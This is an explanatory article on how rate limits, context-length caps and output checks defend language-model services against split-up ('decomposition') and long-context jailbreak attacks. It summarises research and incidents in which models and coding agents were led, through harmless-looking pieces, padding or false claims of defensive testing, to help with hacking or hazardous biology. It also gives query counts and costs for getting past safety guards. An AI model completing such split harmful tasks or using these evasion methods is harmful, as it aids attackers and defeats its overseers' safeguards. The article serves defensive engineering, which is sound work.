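# Rate limits, context length limits and output validation as defences against split-up and long-context misuse of language models

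## The two kinds of attack and the three controls

Rate limits, context length limits and output validation are three controls that a company can place around a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) without retraining it. A rate limit caps how often somebody may use the model. A context length limit caps how much text the model reads at once, and output validation checks that an answer has the form the application expects. All three are ordinary engineering measures, but security teams also look to them for help against two kinds of misuse that safety filters handle badly. The first is a harmful task split into harmless-looking questions. The second is harmful content buried in a very long input, or made effective by one.

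### Requests, conversations and accounts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can draw on while it writes an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same ratio.

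A request is one call from a piece of software to the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the model's interface keeps nothing between calls by default, so the application sends the whole conversation again at every turn. The tenth request in a chat contains the nine earlier questions and answers. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes 55 turns' worth over ten turns. Developers also choose what history to send, and may leave turns out or write the model's earlier "answers" themselves.

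A session is one continuous stretch of use, usually a single chat. A new chat starts with an empty history. An account is the identity under which requests arrive, and one person can hold several. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model sends all its customers' questions through its own account, so that account can carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI, for instance, sets its rate limits per organisation and per project, not per user.

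*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two layers of defence that usually stand between a user and a harmful answer. The first is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. The paper calls this layer brittle because researchers keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that the model complies anyway. The second is a guard, a separate classifier or model that reads the traffic and can block it.

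### Splitting a task into pieces

Suppose a service bans all help with building wheeled robots. A user who asks for plans is refused, but the same user could ask which battery chemistry suits a small vehicle, then how much torque a motor needs to climb a ramp, then how to calibrate a distance sensor. Students ask such questions every day. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these three topics as a harmless analogy. Its point is that the questions are not rewordings of one another. They are related only because the user plans to build a robot with the answers.

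In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers outside the model. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a task that the attack can unlock: the service must refuse the task when asked outright, the attacker's own, weaker model must be unable to do it alone, and each piece must be one that a classifier ought to allow when judging it by itself.

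The attacker needs the weaker model in the second condition for the malicious subtasks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* describes a scheme in which the attacker sends the hard but innocent subtasks to a strong, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious ones to a weak model without safeguards. The strong model never writes anything malicious, so a guard that checks all of its output will not detect the attack.

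People already misuse models this way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators split the attack into small, innocent-seeming tasks, withheld its purpose from the model and told it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, so they did not rely on splitting alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite a case in which people seeking remote jobs under fake identities used a series of ordinary requests to have models draft cover letters and answer interview questions.

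What a defender can do depends heavily on how widely the attacker spreads the pieces, and there are three spans to tell apart.

In the narrowest case, all the pieces fall within one conversation. The decompositions that Pramod and colleagues use have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. Since the application resends the history each time, the last request in such a conversation normally contains all the earlier ones. A guard that reads only the newest message therefore misses evidence that the request already contains.

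The pieces can also be spread over several sessions. The robot builder asks about batteries on Monday and opens a new chat about motors on Tuesday, or, as Liao and colleagues note, switches to a different interface. Each request then contains at most one piece. If the service keeps logs, all the pieces are still recorded under one account, but someone has to look at the logs to find them.

The most widely spread attacks send the pieces through several accounts. Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, the set of requests that a service can tell come from one user, from the set of people who will actually pool the answers, which the service never observes. These groups may not match. For example, three accounts may belong to one robot builder, while a shared office login may mix questions from a dozen strangers. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence system that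 assumes the worst case, a stream of anonymous requests with no reliable account or network information.

### Hiding things in a long input

Long-context smuggling needs only one request, but a very large one. It takes two forms.

In one kind of attack, the harmful request is stated openly, and the amount of text around it makes the model less likely to refuse. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks that involved using software tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary (its results section describes the fall as a halving). GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length.

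The drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusals would have been of little use to an attacker, because at 200,000 tokens the model's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero. The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is more worrying, though the effect was mild. Its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, as its refusals fell slightly. These are 2025 models and the sample is small, but the experiment does show that developers cannot assume refusals tested on short inputs will hold on long ones. Many-shot jailbreaks also depend on length, but they fill the input with examples of the unwanted behaviour rather than neutral padding.

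The other form scatters the harmful content so that a check misses it. For example, the banned robot plan is split into one sentence on page 40 of a manual, another on page 300 and a third on page 900. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that models which refuse a stated harmful request refuse much less often when they have to piece the same request together from a long text. Scattered content can also be harder for guard classifiers to detect, because a few harmful lines make up a tiny share of the text they process. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) treats this as dilution.

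Scattering resembles decomposition within a single request. It is easier to defend against in one respect, because the application already has all the fragments and there is no doubt about who sent them.

### The path of a request

The application layer is the software between the user and the model, and it can count, cut, block or check what passes between them. For example, the robot builder's motor question might go through a workshop-help application that has all the usual controls.

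The application checks the user's identity before it processes the question. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. At this point the application has an account name, perhaps a payment method and a network address. How well later steps can recognise a returning user depends on how good this check was.

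Next, a counter enforces the rate limit. It adds the request to running totals and rejects it if any total has reached its cap. The totals can be requests per minute or per day, tokens per minute, or money spent. The counter holds times and quantities, such as that this is the account's fourth request in an hour and is 2,100 tokens long. An attempt budget instead counts the account's earlier requests that a later stage blocked or flagged as suspicious, so those stages have to report back. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a security guide to AI systems, also recommends a cap on total use across all accounts, to defend against attacks spread over many accounts.

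The length check measures the full request, including history and attached files, before the model reads any of it. Because it measures only length, a 300-page motor catalogue and 300 pages of padding produce the same result.

The application examines the meaning of the text only at the input guard. The guard receives the motor question, detects nothing wrong with it, and passes it on. Configuration and cost determine whether the guard also receives earlier turns, earlier sessions or the whole of an attached file.

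The model then processes the whole request and either answers or refuses. Anthropic's interface marks a refusal with a code and the category of policy behind it, which an application can feed into an attempt budget.

The answer now goes through the output check, which may do two different jobs. One is to validate the answer against an output schema, a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that an answer must have. If the workshop application requires a part number, a quantity and a torque in newton metres, this check rejects an essay on any subject but accepts any well-formed parts list, regardless of what the parts are for. The other job is to judge the content, which an output guard does better when it is also given the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant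 certain chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. Replacing separate input and output guards with a single guard that reads the whole exchange cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers. The single guard needed 50% more computing, which the company then reduced by screening all traffic with a first stage that uses less computing.

The last step is releasing the answer to the user. Many applications stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it, and they cannot take back words the user has already read. Holding the answer until the checks finish delays it for every user. OpenAI delays streamed answers only for users who may be breaking its policies. After release, the application cannot track how the answer is used. The user may put the torque figure in a homework sheet or in a notebook beside six other answers.

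### What one request cannot settle

A stateless check judges each request on its own, while a stateful check also considers earlier requests. *TwinGate* writes both checks as functions that return a verdict. The stateless function takes only *q*<sub>t</sub>, the request that arrives at time *t*. The stateful function takes the pair (*q*<sub>t</sub>, *H*<sub>t−1</sub>), where *H*<sub>t−1</sub> is the record of all requests before *q*<sub>t</sub>.

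If a student and the robot builder send the same question about torque, word for word, the stateless check receives identical inputs and returns identical verdicts. It must therefore either refuse the student or help the builder. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the check would still block both with the same probability. A better classifier doesn't help either, because the question is harmless on its own, and the harm comes from a combination that isn't in the input. Sun and colleagues built their test set around this difficulty. It pairs the 365 pieces of functionality that their attack tasks require with 11,393 requests from innocent users for the same pieces.

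The argument assumes that each part of a split-up request looks harmless, but attackers do not always manage this. When Brown and colleagues cut forbidden biology questions into parts, GPT-5 still refused about half of them. Stateless guards and refusal training therefore catch careless splitting and make attackers work harder, but they cannot catch a part that an innocent person would have sent in the same words.

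So the defender needs to keep a record of past requests, and it matters what that record contains. Under its stateful enforcement for GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels, and withdraws access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It can also block a single end user if the application attaches a stable identifier to each person's requests. But a count of risky requests relies on judging each request separately, so seven robot questions that each score as harmless add nothing to the count. To catch them, a stateful monitor has to judge the contents of the requests together, which it can do only for requests it can link.

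Rate limits are also stateful in this sense, but they track only the amount and frequency of use, not its content. Length limits and schema validation check one request or one answer at a time.

### Controls borrowed from other purposes

Operators first adopted rate limits and length limits to control cost and keep their services available. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse as the first reason for rate limits, but its example is a flood of requests meant to overload the service. The other two reasons are fair access and a manageable load on the servers. In early 2026 Anthropic charged twice the normal input price for requests above 200,000 tokens and set separate rate limits for them, and OpenAI still has a separate limit for long requests to some models.

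OWASP argues that rate limits on AI systems also slow down the trial and error that many attacks need. At one interaction a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week, which is long enough for somebody to notice. The guide acknowledges that rate limits don't stop attacks that succeed on the first try or arrive slowly. A request counter could detect the espionage operation of 2025, which made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. But seven questions about a robot would fall far below the limit on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, which allows 5,000 requests a minute.

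The published evidence for length limits is weaker. OpenAI advises developers to limit how much users can type, to help guard against prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input to take over its behaviour), and to cap the length of answers to reduce misuse, but it gives no measurements for either. A cap that an operator chose to protect its servers may also stop an attacker, but someone has to show that it does at the setting the service uses.

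## Estimating what an attack needs: requests, tokens and accounts

A useful limit caps a resource that the attack needs, at a level that still leaves enough for legitimate users. Suppose an attack needs at least *a* units of some resource, such as requests per day, and the heaviest legitimate user needs *h*. The cap *L* must then satisfy *h* ≤ *L* < *a*. If *a* is smaller than *h*, every cap that stops the attacker also stops some legitimate users. For example, the robot builder needs seven answers, while a student revising for an engineering exam might ask thirty questions in an evening, so any cap on requests that stops the robot builder would also stop the student.

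Whoever sets the limits must therefore first estimate *a* for each kind of attack. The estimate covers four resources, which are requests, tokens, accounts and output freedom (how freely the model must be able to answer for the attacker to benefit).

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting calls to the attacked model before anything else. Every attack on a hosted model requires these calls, anyone can count them exactly, and providers already limit them. Many attackers also run a second model on their own machines to draft and revise prompts. The service's limits don't affect this work because it never reaches the service, and some attacks do a lot of it so they can make fewer calls.

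The value of *a* also depends on how often the attack has to succeed. He and colleagues therefore report the share of harmful tasks on which an attack succeeds within at most *B* calls, for every *B* up to 100. Against one small Llama model, a systematic search method succeeded on 60.5% of tasks within five calls, compared with 43.5% for plain random retries. Within a hundred calls, random retries did better, succeeding on 96.0% of tasks compared with 91.5% for the search method. A success rate published without a number of calls is little help in deciding where to set a cap.

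### A strong model and a weak one

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt developed the two-model form of decomposition in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Others had already argued that a censored model could complete some harmful tasks in harmless steps. Adding a second, weak model extends this to tasks in which some steps are openly malicious.

In the simplest experiment, a person decided in advance how to split the task. The strong model wrote secure code for an ordinary programming task in one call, and the weak model then edited a security hole into it. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Mistral 7B, a more compliant weak model, gained less from the combination, rising from 24% alone to 50% with Opus.

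Some tasks have no obvious split, so the researchers also had the weak model invent three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solved these, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 hacking scripts, this raised the success rate of the open model Mixtral 8x7B from 11% to 22%. In both experiments, GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, and its judgement is weaker evidence than running the code.

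A provider's limits slowed a third experiment, which involved writing political messages tailored to a person's past posts. The prompts therefore often ran to tens of thousands of tokens, and testing a single strong model took days. But the researchers were working through 200 cases. An attacker with one target would have needed only three such prompts, so the limits would hardly have delayed them.

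Brown and colleagues' more basic objection is that later strong models such as GPT-4o answer the published example tasks when asked outright. An attacker has no reason to split up a request that the model would answer anyway.

### Misuse uplift

Their own measure, misuse uplift, is the help that a strong model adds to what the attacker could already do. For a set of harmful tasks *T*,

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

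where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. If a freely downloadable model already does the job, uplift is zero, and a limit on the strong model costs honest users something and protects nobody.

Measuring uplift takes tasks that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong. Most existing tests fail on one count or the other. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading test of hazardous knowledge. They therefore built *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD), a procedure for generating harder questions. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing multiple-choice questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones, and three filters followed:

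- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- A Claude Sonnet model had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions.

The answer key comes from agreement between models rather than from an expert, so some "correct" answers may be wrong. With 50 questions, a gap of a few percentage points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

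In the attack, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B splits each question, the strong model answers the parts, and Qwen combines the answers. Every attack, including the four ordinary jailbreak methods that Brown and colleagues ran for comparison, could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table shows the percentage of questions each approach got right. The last column shows results when Qwen had extra training on harmless exam questions.

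| Strong model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

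Decomposition clearly beats the jailbreaks only on GPT-5 and o3. It is by far the most effective approach against GPT-5, which resists jailbreaks best. On the other models, an attacker with twelve calls does about as well with a jailbreak, though Brown and colleagues also found jailbreak prompts easier to detect.

The jump from 1.3% to about 50% overstates the uplift, because GPT-5's direct score counts refusals as wrong answers. An attacker who guessed among the four options would get 25%. When Qwen did all three jobs itself, including answering the parts, it scored between 28% and 33%. By the paper's definition, GPT-5 therefore adds roughly 20 to 25 percentage points. Allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 50.6% corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers, which is still a lot of help from twelve harmless-looking questions.

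Uplift also shrinks as the attacker's own model improves. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open models and six sub-questions. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of questions correctly both alone and with GPT-5's help, although help from Gemini 2.5 added 12 points. Qwen3-235B's scores are probably inflated, because a Qwen3 model helped define the correct answers. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, partly because it refused many questions when alone. An operator should therefore check what its model can do that open models cannot, and check again whenever a strong new open model appears.

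A cap that reduces the number of sub-questions would weaken the attack but not end it. With GPT-4.1 as the strong model, accuracy rose as the attacker used more sub-questions. When the model was willing to answer a question, splitting it gave worse results than asking it directly. On a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, the uplift was modest, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

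### Agents that carry out the pieces

The models in that table date from 2024 and 2025, and they only answered questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as agents that operate databases, code repositories and file stores. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records or tampering with invoices. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average, and the researchers cleared the conversation history after each subtask. Three guard models judged the subtasks separately and labelled about 97% of them harmless.

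Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, and 6% to 17% when given them in pieces. Their rate of complete success rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The rate for the seventh, a small open coding model that refused few tasks even when they were whole, rose from 16% to 32%.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers read the records and attributed the difference to overthinking, so it is not a sign of better safeguards. Across the seven agents, refusals account for 3% to 32% of failures on split tasks, and the rest are ordinary mistakes in operating the software.

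It is harder to say how much of this is uplift than it was in the biology test. Kothamasu and colleagues' weak baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, completed none of the tasks. But one of the six agents that refused whole tasks was GLM-5.3, a large model that anyone can download. An attacker who removed its refusals, which Brown and colleagues say takes only modest retraining, might not need a guarded model.

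A split-up attack can succeed in three steps. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 sets of three routine-looking work tickets for coding agents. Completing all three tickets in a set creates a security hole in the resulting web application. Nine agents produced a hole that a test program could exploit in 53% to 86% of the sets, and they refused only twice in the whole experiment. When four of the agents were asked directly for the same holes, they produced them at most 20% of the time. The 53% to 86% success rates are for well-made attacks, because Steinberg and Gal kept only sets in which each ticket read like normal work.

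The agents usually saw each ticket in a fresh session. When they could remember all three tickets, the attack's success rate fell by 2 to 23 percentage points for those four agents. Steinberg and Gal say this is about half the gap between split and direct requests, but for these agents it is about a third at most. The attack therefore doesn't depend on separate sessions or accounts. The attacker here doesn't need an account with the model's provider either, only the ability to add tickets to a company's task list.

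Three tickets or six subtasks would take dozens or hundreds of requests, because an agent normally calls the model again after each action. A developer's agent fixing a real bug would make just as many, so the higher count doesn't help a cap distinguish misuse from legitimate work.

### What criminals' own logs show

All these attacks took place in laboratories. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people who had used AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. Some users got past refusals by splitting risky work across sessions and files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, for instance by saying they owned the equipment, and the model complied.

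One toolkit in the collection, Hephaestus, closely resembles the laboratory attacks. It used neutral language and divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks, so that no agent was given the whole objective. Talos found little to no evidence that the models resisted.

In the logs, one operator's 64 sessions contained more than 500 shell commands, and another's two sessions contained more than 4,200 tool actions. Such heavy use would stand out on a quiet account. However, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, some of the hackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts and access tokens, and heavy use may be normal for those businesses.

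Simple methods were enough for the hackers in this sample, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common decomposition is. Talos doesn't report the number of attempts, successes or refusals, or how often the hackers used each method. According to Axios, the hackers exposed the logs by accident. The sample therefore probably leaves out careful operators, who are the most likely to use elaborate evasion. The logs also come from programs on the hackers' own machines, mainly coding tools, so they leave out much of what people do on chat websites.

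In one case in the logs, a guarded model refused to help attack small applications inside the messaging service Telegram, and the operator switched to an uncensored model and continued with considerable success. A tighter limit on the guarded model would have made no difference to that operation.

### Searching for a jailbreak

An attacker who wants the model to grant a forbidden request outright may need to send anywhere from one request to hundreds of thousands to find wording that works. The number depends mainly on whether a dedicated safeguard protects the model.

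He and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o families without such guards, allowing at most 100 calls per task. The most efficient automated method succeeded on 98.7% of tasks and needed 3.9 calls on average. Random retries succeeded on 81.3% and averaged 42.5 calls, counting each failure as 100. The tasks came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Brown and colleagues found that with a simple jailbreak, most models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks. The low call counts therefore measure how many calls it takes to get past a refusal, even though the attacker may be able to get the refused material elsewhere.

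Newer models resist better, but an attacker still learns quickly whether a request will work. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. The strongest automated search succeeded on 8.5% of them against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, counting only successes that at least four of five judge models confirmed. Successes usually came within one or two rounds of revision, and further rounds added little. An attacker who wants one particular answer will therefore usually fail, however many requests the service allows, but one who will accept any harmful answer can move on to the next request after a few tries. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers or splitting the forbidden text within a single prompt, worked in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models Franco tested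 them on.

Dedicated guards raise the number of requests an attack needs by several orders of magnitude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often paid human testers found a serious weakness in three versions of Anthropic's guard. A serious weakness was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries, 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000, or one per 53,000 to 114,000 queries. These totals pool the work of many people, including those who found nothing, so a skilled individual may need far fewer queries.

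Automated search takes even more requests. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, needed about 660,000 queries ($330) to defeat one of Anthropic's guards and 800,000 ($210) to defeat one of OpenAI's, using accounts that were exempt from bans. If only the request limit applied, OpenAI's lowest paid tier would allow 800,000 queries in under three hours. The enormous number of blocked requests would reveal the search and quickly use up an attempt budget.

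### The requirements side by side

The attacks divide along similar lines in how much freedom they need in the model's output. A decomposition attack needs little, because the model returns only what an honest user would also receive. Even if the workshop application can return only a part number and a torque, the robot builder still gets the torque. The aim of a jailbreak is usually a long, detailed text that the application was never meant to produce, so a strict output schema removes much of its value. Attacks that scatter a request through a long input often also tell the model to disguise its answer, which makes the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and the model's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

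None of these attacks inherently needs more than one account. Extra accounts help an attacker avoid bans or, as Sun and colleagues point out, spread a task across identities that the service cannot link.

The main lesson for setting limits is that decomposition may need only a few requests, well within normal use, while searching for a way past a dedicated guard may need many thousands. The table shows what each attack used in the experiments, an upper bound on what a better attacker would need.

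| Attack | Requests | Tokens per request | Accounts | Output freedom needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model plus weak model (Jones and colleagues) | 1 to 3 to the strong model | Usually few; tens of thousands where the source material is long | One | Ordinary code, text or images |
| Split biology question (Brown and colleagues) | Up to 12 | Few | One | Short factual answers |
| Split agent task (Kothamasu and colleagues) | 3 to 9 subtasks, each with several model calls | Grows as the agent works | One | Permission to use tools |
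| Routine work tickets (Steinberg and Gal) | 3 tickets, each with several model calls | Grows as the agent works | None of the attacker's own | Permission to change code |
| Padding with neutral text (Hadeliya and colleagues) | 1 | Up to 200,000 tested | One | Whatever the harmful task needs |
| Request scattered through a long input (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1, once the attacker has a version that works | Enough harmless text to hide the pieces | One | Free text, often in disguise |
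| Automated search, no dedicated guard (He and colleagues) | 4 to 80 on average, depending on the method | Few | One | Free text |
| Automated search, recent Anthropic models (Franco) | Usually one or two rounds of revision; works on 5% to 9% of requests | Few | One | Free text |
| Human search against a dedicated guard (Cunningham and colleagues) | 53,000 to 114,000 per serious weakness, pooled over testers | Varies | Many testers | Long, detailed text |
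| Automated search against a dedicated guard (Davies and colleagues) | 660,000 to 800,000 | Few | Exempt from bans in the test; probably many otherwise | Long, detailed text |

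## Setting rate limits and attempt budgets

No single cap on use suits all the attacks, because they need very different numbers of requests. The right cap depends on how the application counts use and how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

### How a token bucket works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is an algorithm called a token bucket, which Anthropic uses for its own interface. The tokens in the bucket are permits to send a request, not pieces of text, so it is easier to think of them as credits. Each user has a bucket with two settings: its capacity *C*, which is the most credits it can hold, and its refill rate *r*. Whenever a request arrives, the application does the following:

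1. It adds *r* × *t* credits, where *t* is the time since it last updated the bucket, but never fills the bucket beyond *C*.
2. If the bucket holds enough credits for the request, it deducts them and lets the request through. A request usually costs one credit, though the application can charge more for a long one.
3. If the bucket holds too few, it rejects the request or holds it back until the bucket has refilled.

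Suppose the workshop application gives each user a capacity of 10 credits and a refill of one credit a minute. A student's evening might look like this:

| Time | Credits after refill | Requests sent | Let through | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00:00 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 19:03:00 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 19:03:30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 19:04:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20:00:00 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

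By 20:00 the student has waited 56 minutes, but the bucket holds only 10 credits because credits beyond its capacity are lost. In any stretch of *T* minutes, a user can send at most *C* + *rT* requests, which here is 70 in an hour and 1,450 in a day. The capacity limits how large a burst the student can send, and the refill rate limits how much an attacker can send in the long run. An operator who wants to hold users to 1,000 requests a day therefore needs a second limit over a longer period, and each request must pass both.

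The simplest alternative is a counter that resets at a fixed time, as Google's daily request quotas do at midnight Pacific time. A user can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, so a cap of 1,000 requests a day permits 2,000 within minutes. A rolling window, which Google uses for some of its spending limits, prevents this, but an exact one has to store the arrival time of each recent request. A token bucket stores only the current balance and the time of the last update.

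### What to count, and against whom

Requests are the easiest thing to count, but one request can contain a lot of work. OpenAI advises developers who run into its request limit to put several tasks into each request. An attacker can do the same, but if they have split up a harmful task, the guard would then check several of the pieces together.

Token counts track the work more closely, but providers define them to suit their own servers. For most models, Anthropic's limit on input tokens excludes text the system has recently processed and cached. If a user asks a 50-token question about a cached document of 200,000 tokens, only the 50 tokens count. With a limit of two million tokens a minute and 80% of the input cached, a customer can send ten million. This makes sense for managing capacity, since cached text needs less computing. But someone who resends the same enormous input with a small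 change at the end uses almost none of the allowance, so an operator worried about long inputs has to count their full length separately.

Spending limits measure the use of cheap and expensive models on one scale and protect the customer from an unexpected bill. They are a poor measure of danger because harmful answers are often short and therefore cost little. For agents, OWASP also recommends capping the number of tool calls, outgoing requests to other services and workflow steps for each agent and each session, with tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content.

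The application also has to decide which requests to count together. If there is no login, OWASP suggests counting by network address or device fingerprint, a profile of the user's browser and machine. A count per session is easy to keep, but it restarts whenever the user opens a new chat. Customers can also get around a count per key, the secret code their software sends with each request, if they can create as many keys as they like. Google therefore applies its limits to a whole project. For limiting misuse, counting per user is most useful, provided that people cannot easily get new accounts.

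The large providers don't set separate limits for individual users of other companies' products. If the workshop application has 2,000 users, they all share a single allowance, and one user can use it up and leave the other 1,999 with errors. OpenAI tells developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user. The overall cap that OWASP recommends has the same problem, because an attacker who sends enough traffic to reach it can shut everyone out.

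### What happens at the limit

The mildest response is to delay the request. A ten-second delay adds less than a minute to a task of five questions, but 76 days to a search that sends 660,000 requests one after another. A searcher can get around this by sending requests in parallel, so a delay also needs a cap on simultaneous requests.

Providers usually reject requests that exceed the limit and return an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI counts rejected requests towards the limit per minute, so a program that keeps resending them stays blocked for longer. For users who exceed their personal limit, OpenAI suggests either a hard cap or a manual review. A review is suitable when heavy use might have a good explanation.

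Of the possible responses, suspension does the most damage when applied by mistake, and high volume alone is weak grounds for it. OWASP advises matching the response to how certain the detection is. It also says that every rate limit breach must be logged and may need to trigger an incident investigation. If an application rejects excess requests without recording them, its operators lose a chance to notice an attack before it succeeds.

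### What the large providers allow

The published limits are far too high to restrict misuse by volume. The table gives the range from the lowest to the highest standard paid tier. The request and token figures come from Anthropic's limits for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares a limit | Organisation | Organisation and project | Project |
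| Requests a minute | 4,000 to 13,000 | 5,000 to 15,000 | Visible only in the customer's account |
| Tokens a minute | 500,000 to 4 million uncached input; 100,000 to 800,000 output | 1 million to 40 million | Visible only in the customer's account |
| Spending | $500 to $200,000 a month | A monthly limit approved for each organisation | $10 to $200 in ten minutes, plus a billing cap of $250 to over $100,000 |

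The $500 monthly spending cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier would not stop an automated search like the one by Davies and colleagues, which cost about $330. New customers may start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse.

These figures have risen quickly. The software developer Simon Willison recorded in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (2025) that OpenAI raised the lowest paid tier for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. The lowest paid tier for GPT-6 Astra allows a million. The increase probably reflects the supply of computing and customers' demand for it rather than a lower risk of misuse, so an operator can't treat a provider's limit as a judgement about how much use is safe.

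OWASP's guidance treats resource exhaustion, or unbounded consumption, as a separate threat and advises operators to judge a limit by how long it would delay an attack. OWASP estimates that attacks that search for inputs a model misjudges take thousands of requests, some attempts to extract data or manipulate a model take dozens or hundreds, and an attack already perfected on a similar model elsewhere takes none.

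### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chances of independent events multiply, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*P*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

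If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success in 10 attempts, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. While the number of attempts, *N*, is much smaller than 1/*p*, the chance is roughly *pN*, so halving the attempts roughly halves the risk. Once *N* exceeds 1/*p* (1,000 here), the attacker will probably succeed anyway, and lowering the cap modestly does little to reduce the risk.

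An operator can also solve the formula for the number of attempts. To keep an attacker's chance of success below *q*, the number of attempts must not exceed ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*). For *q* = 1% and *p* = 0.1%, the limit is ten attempts.

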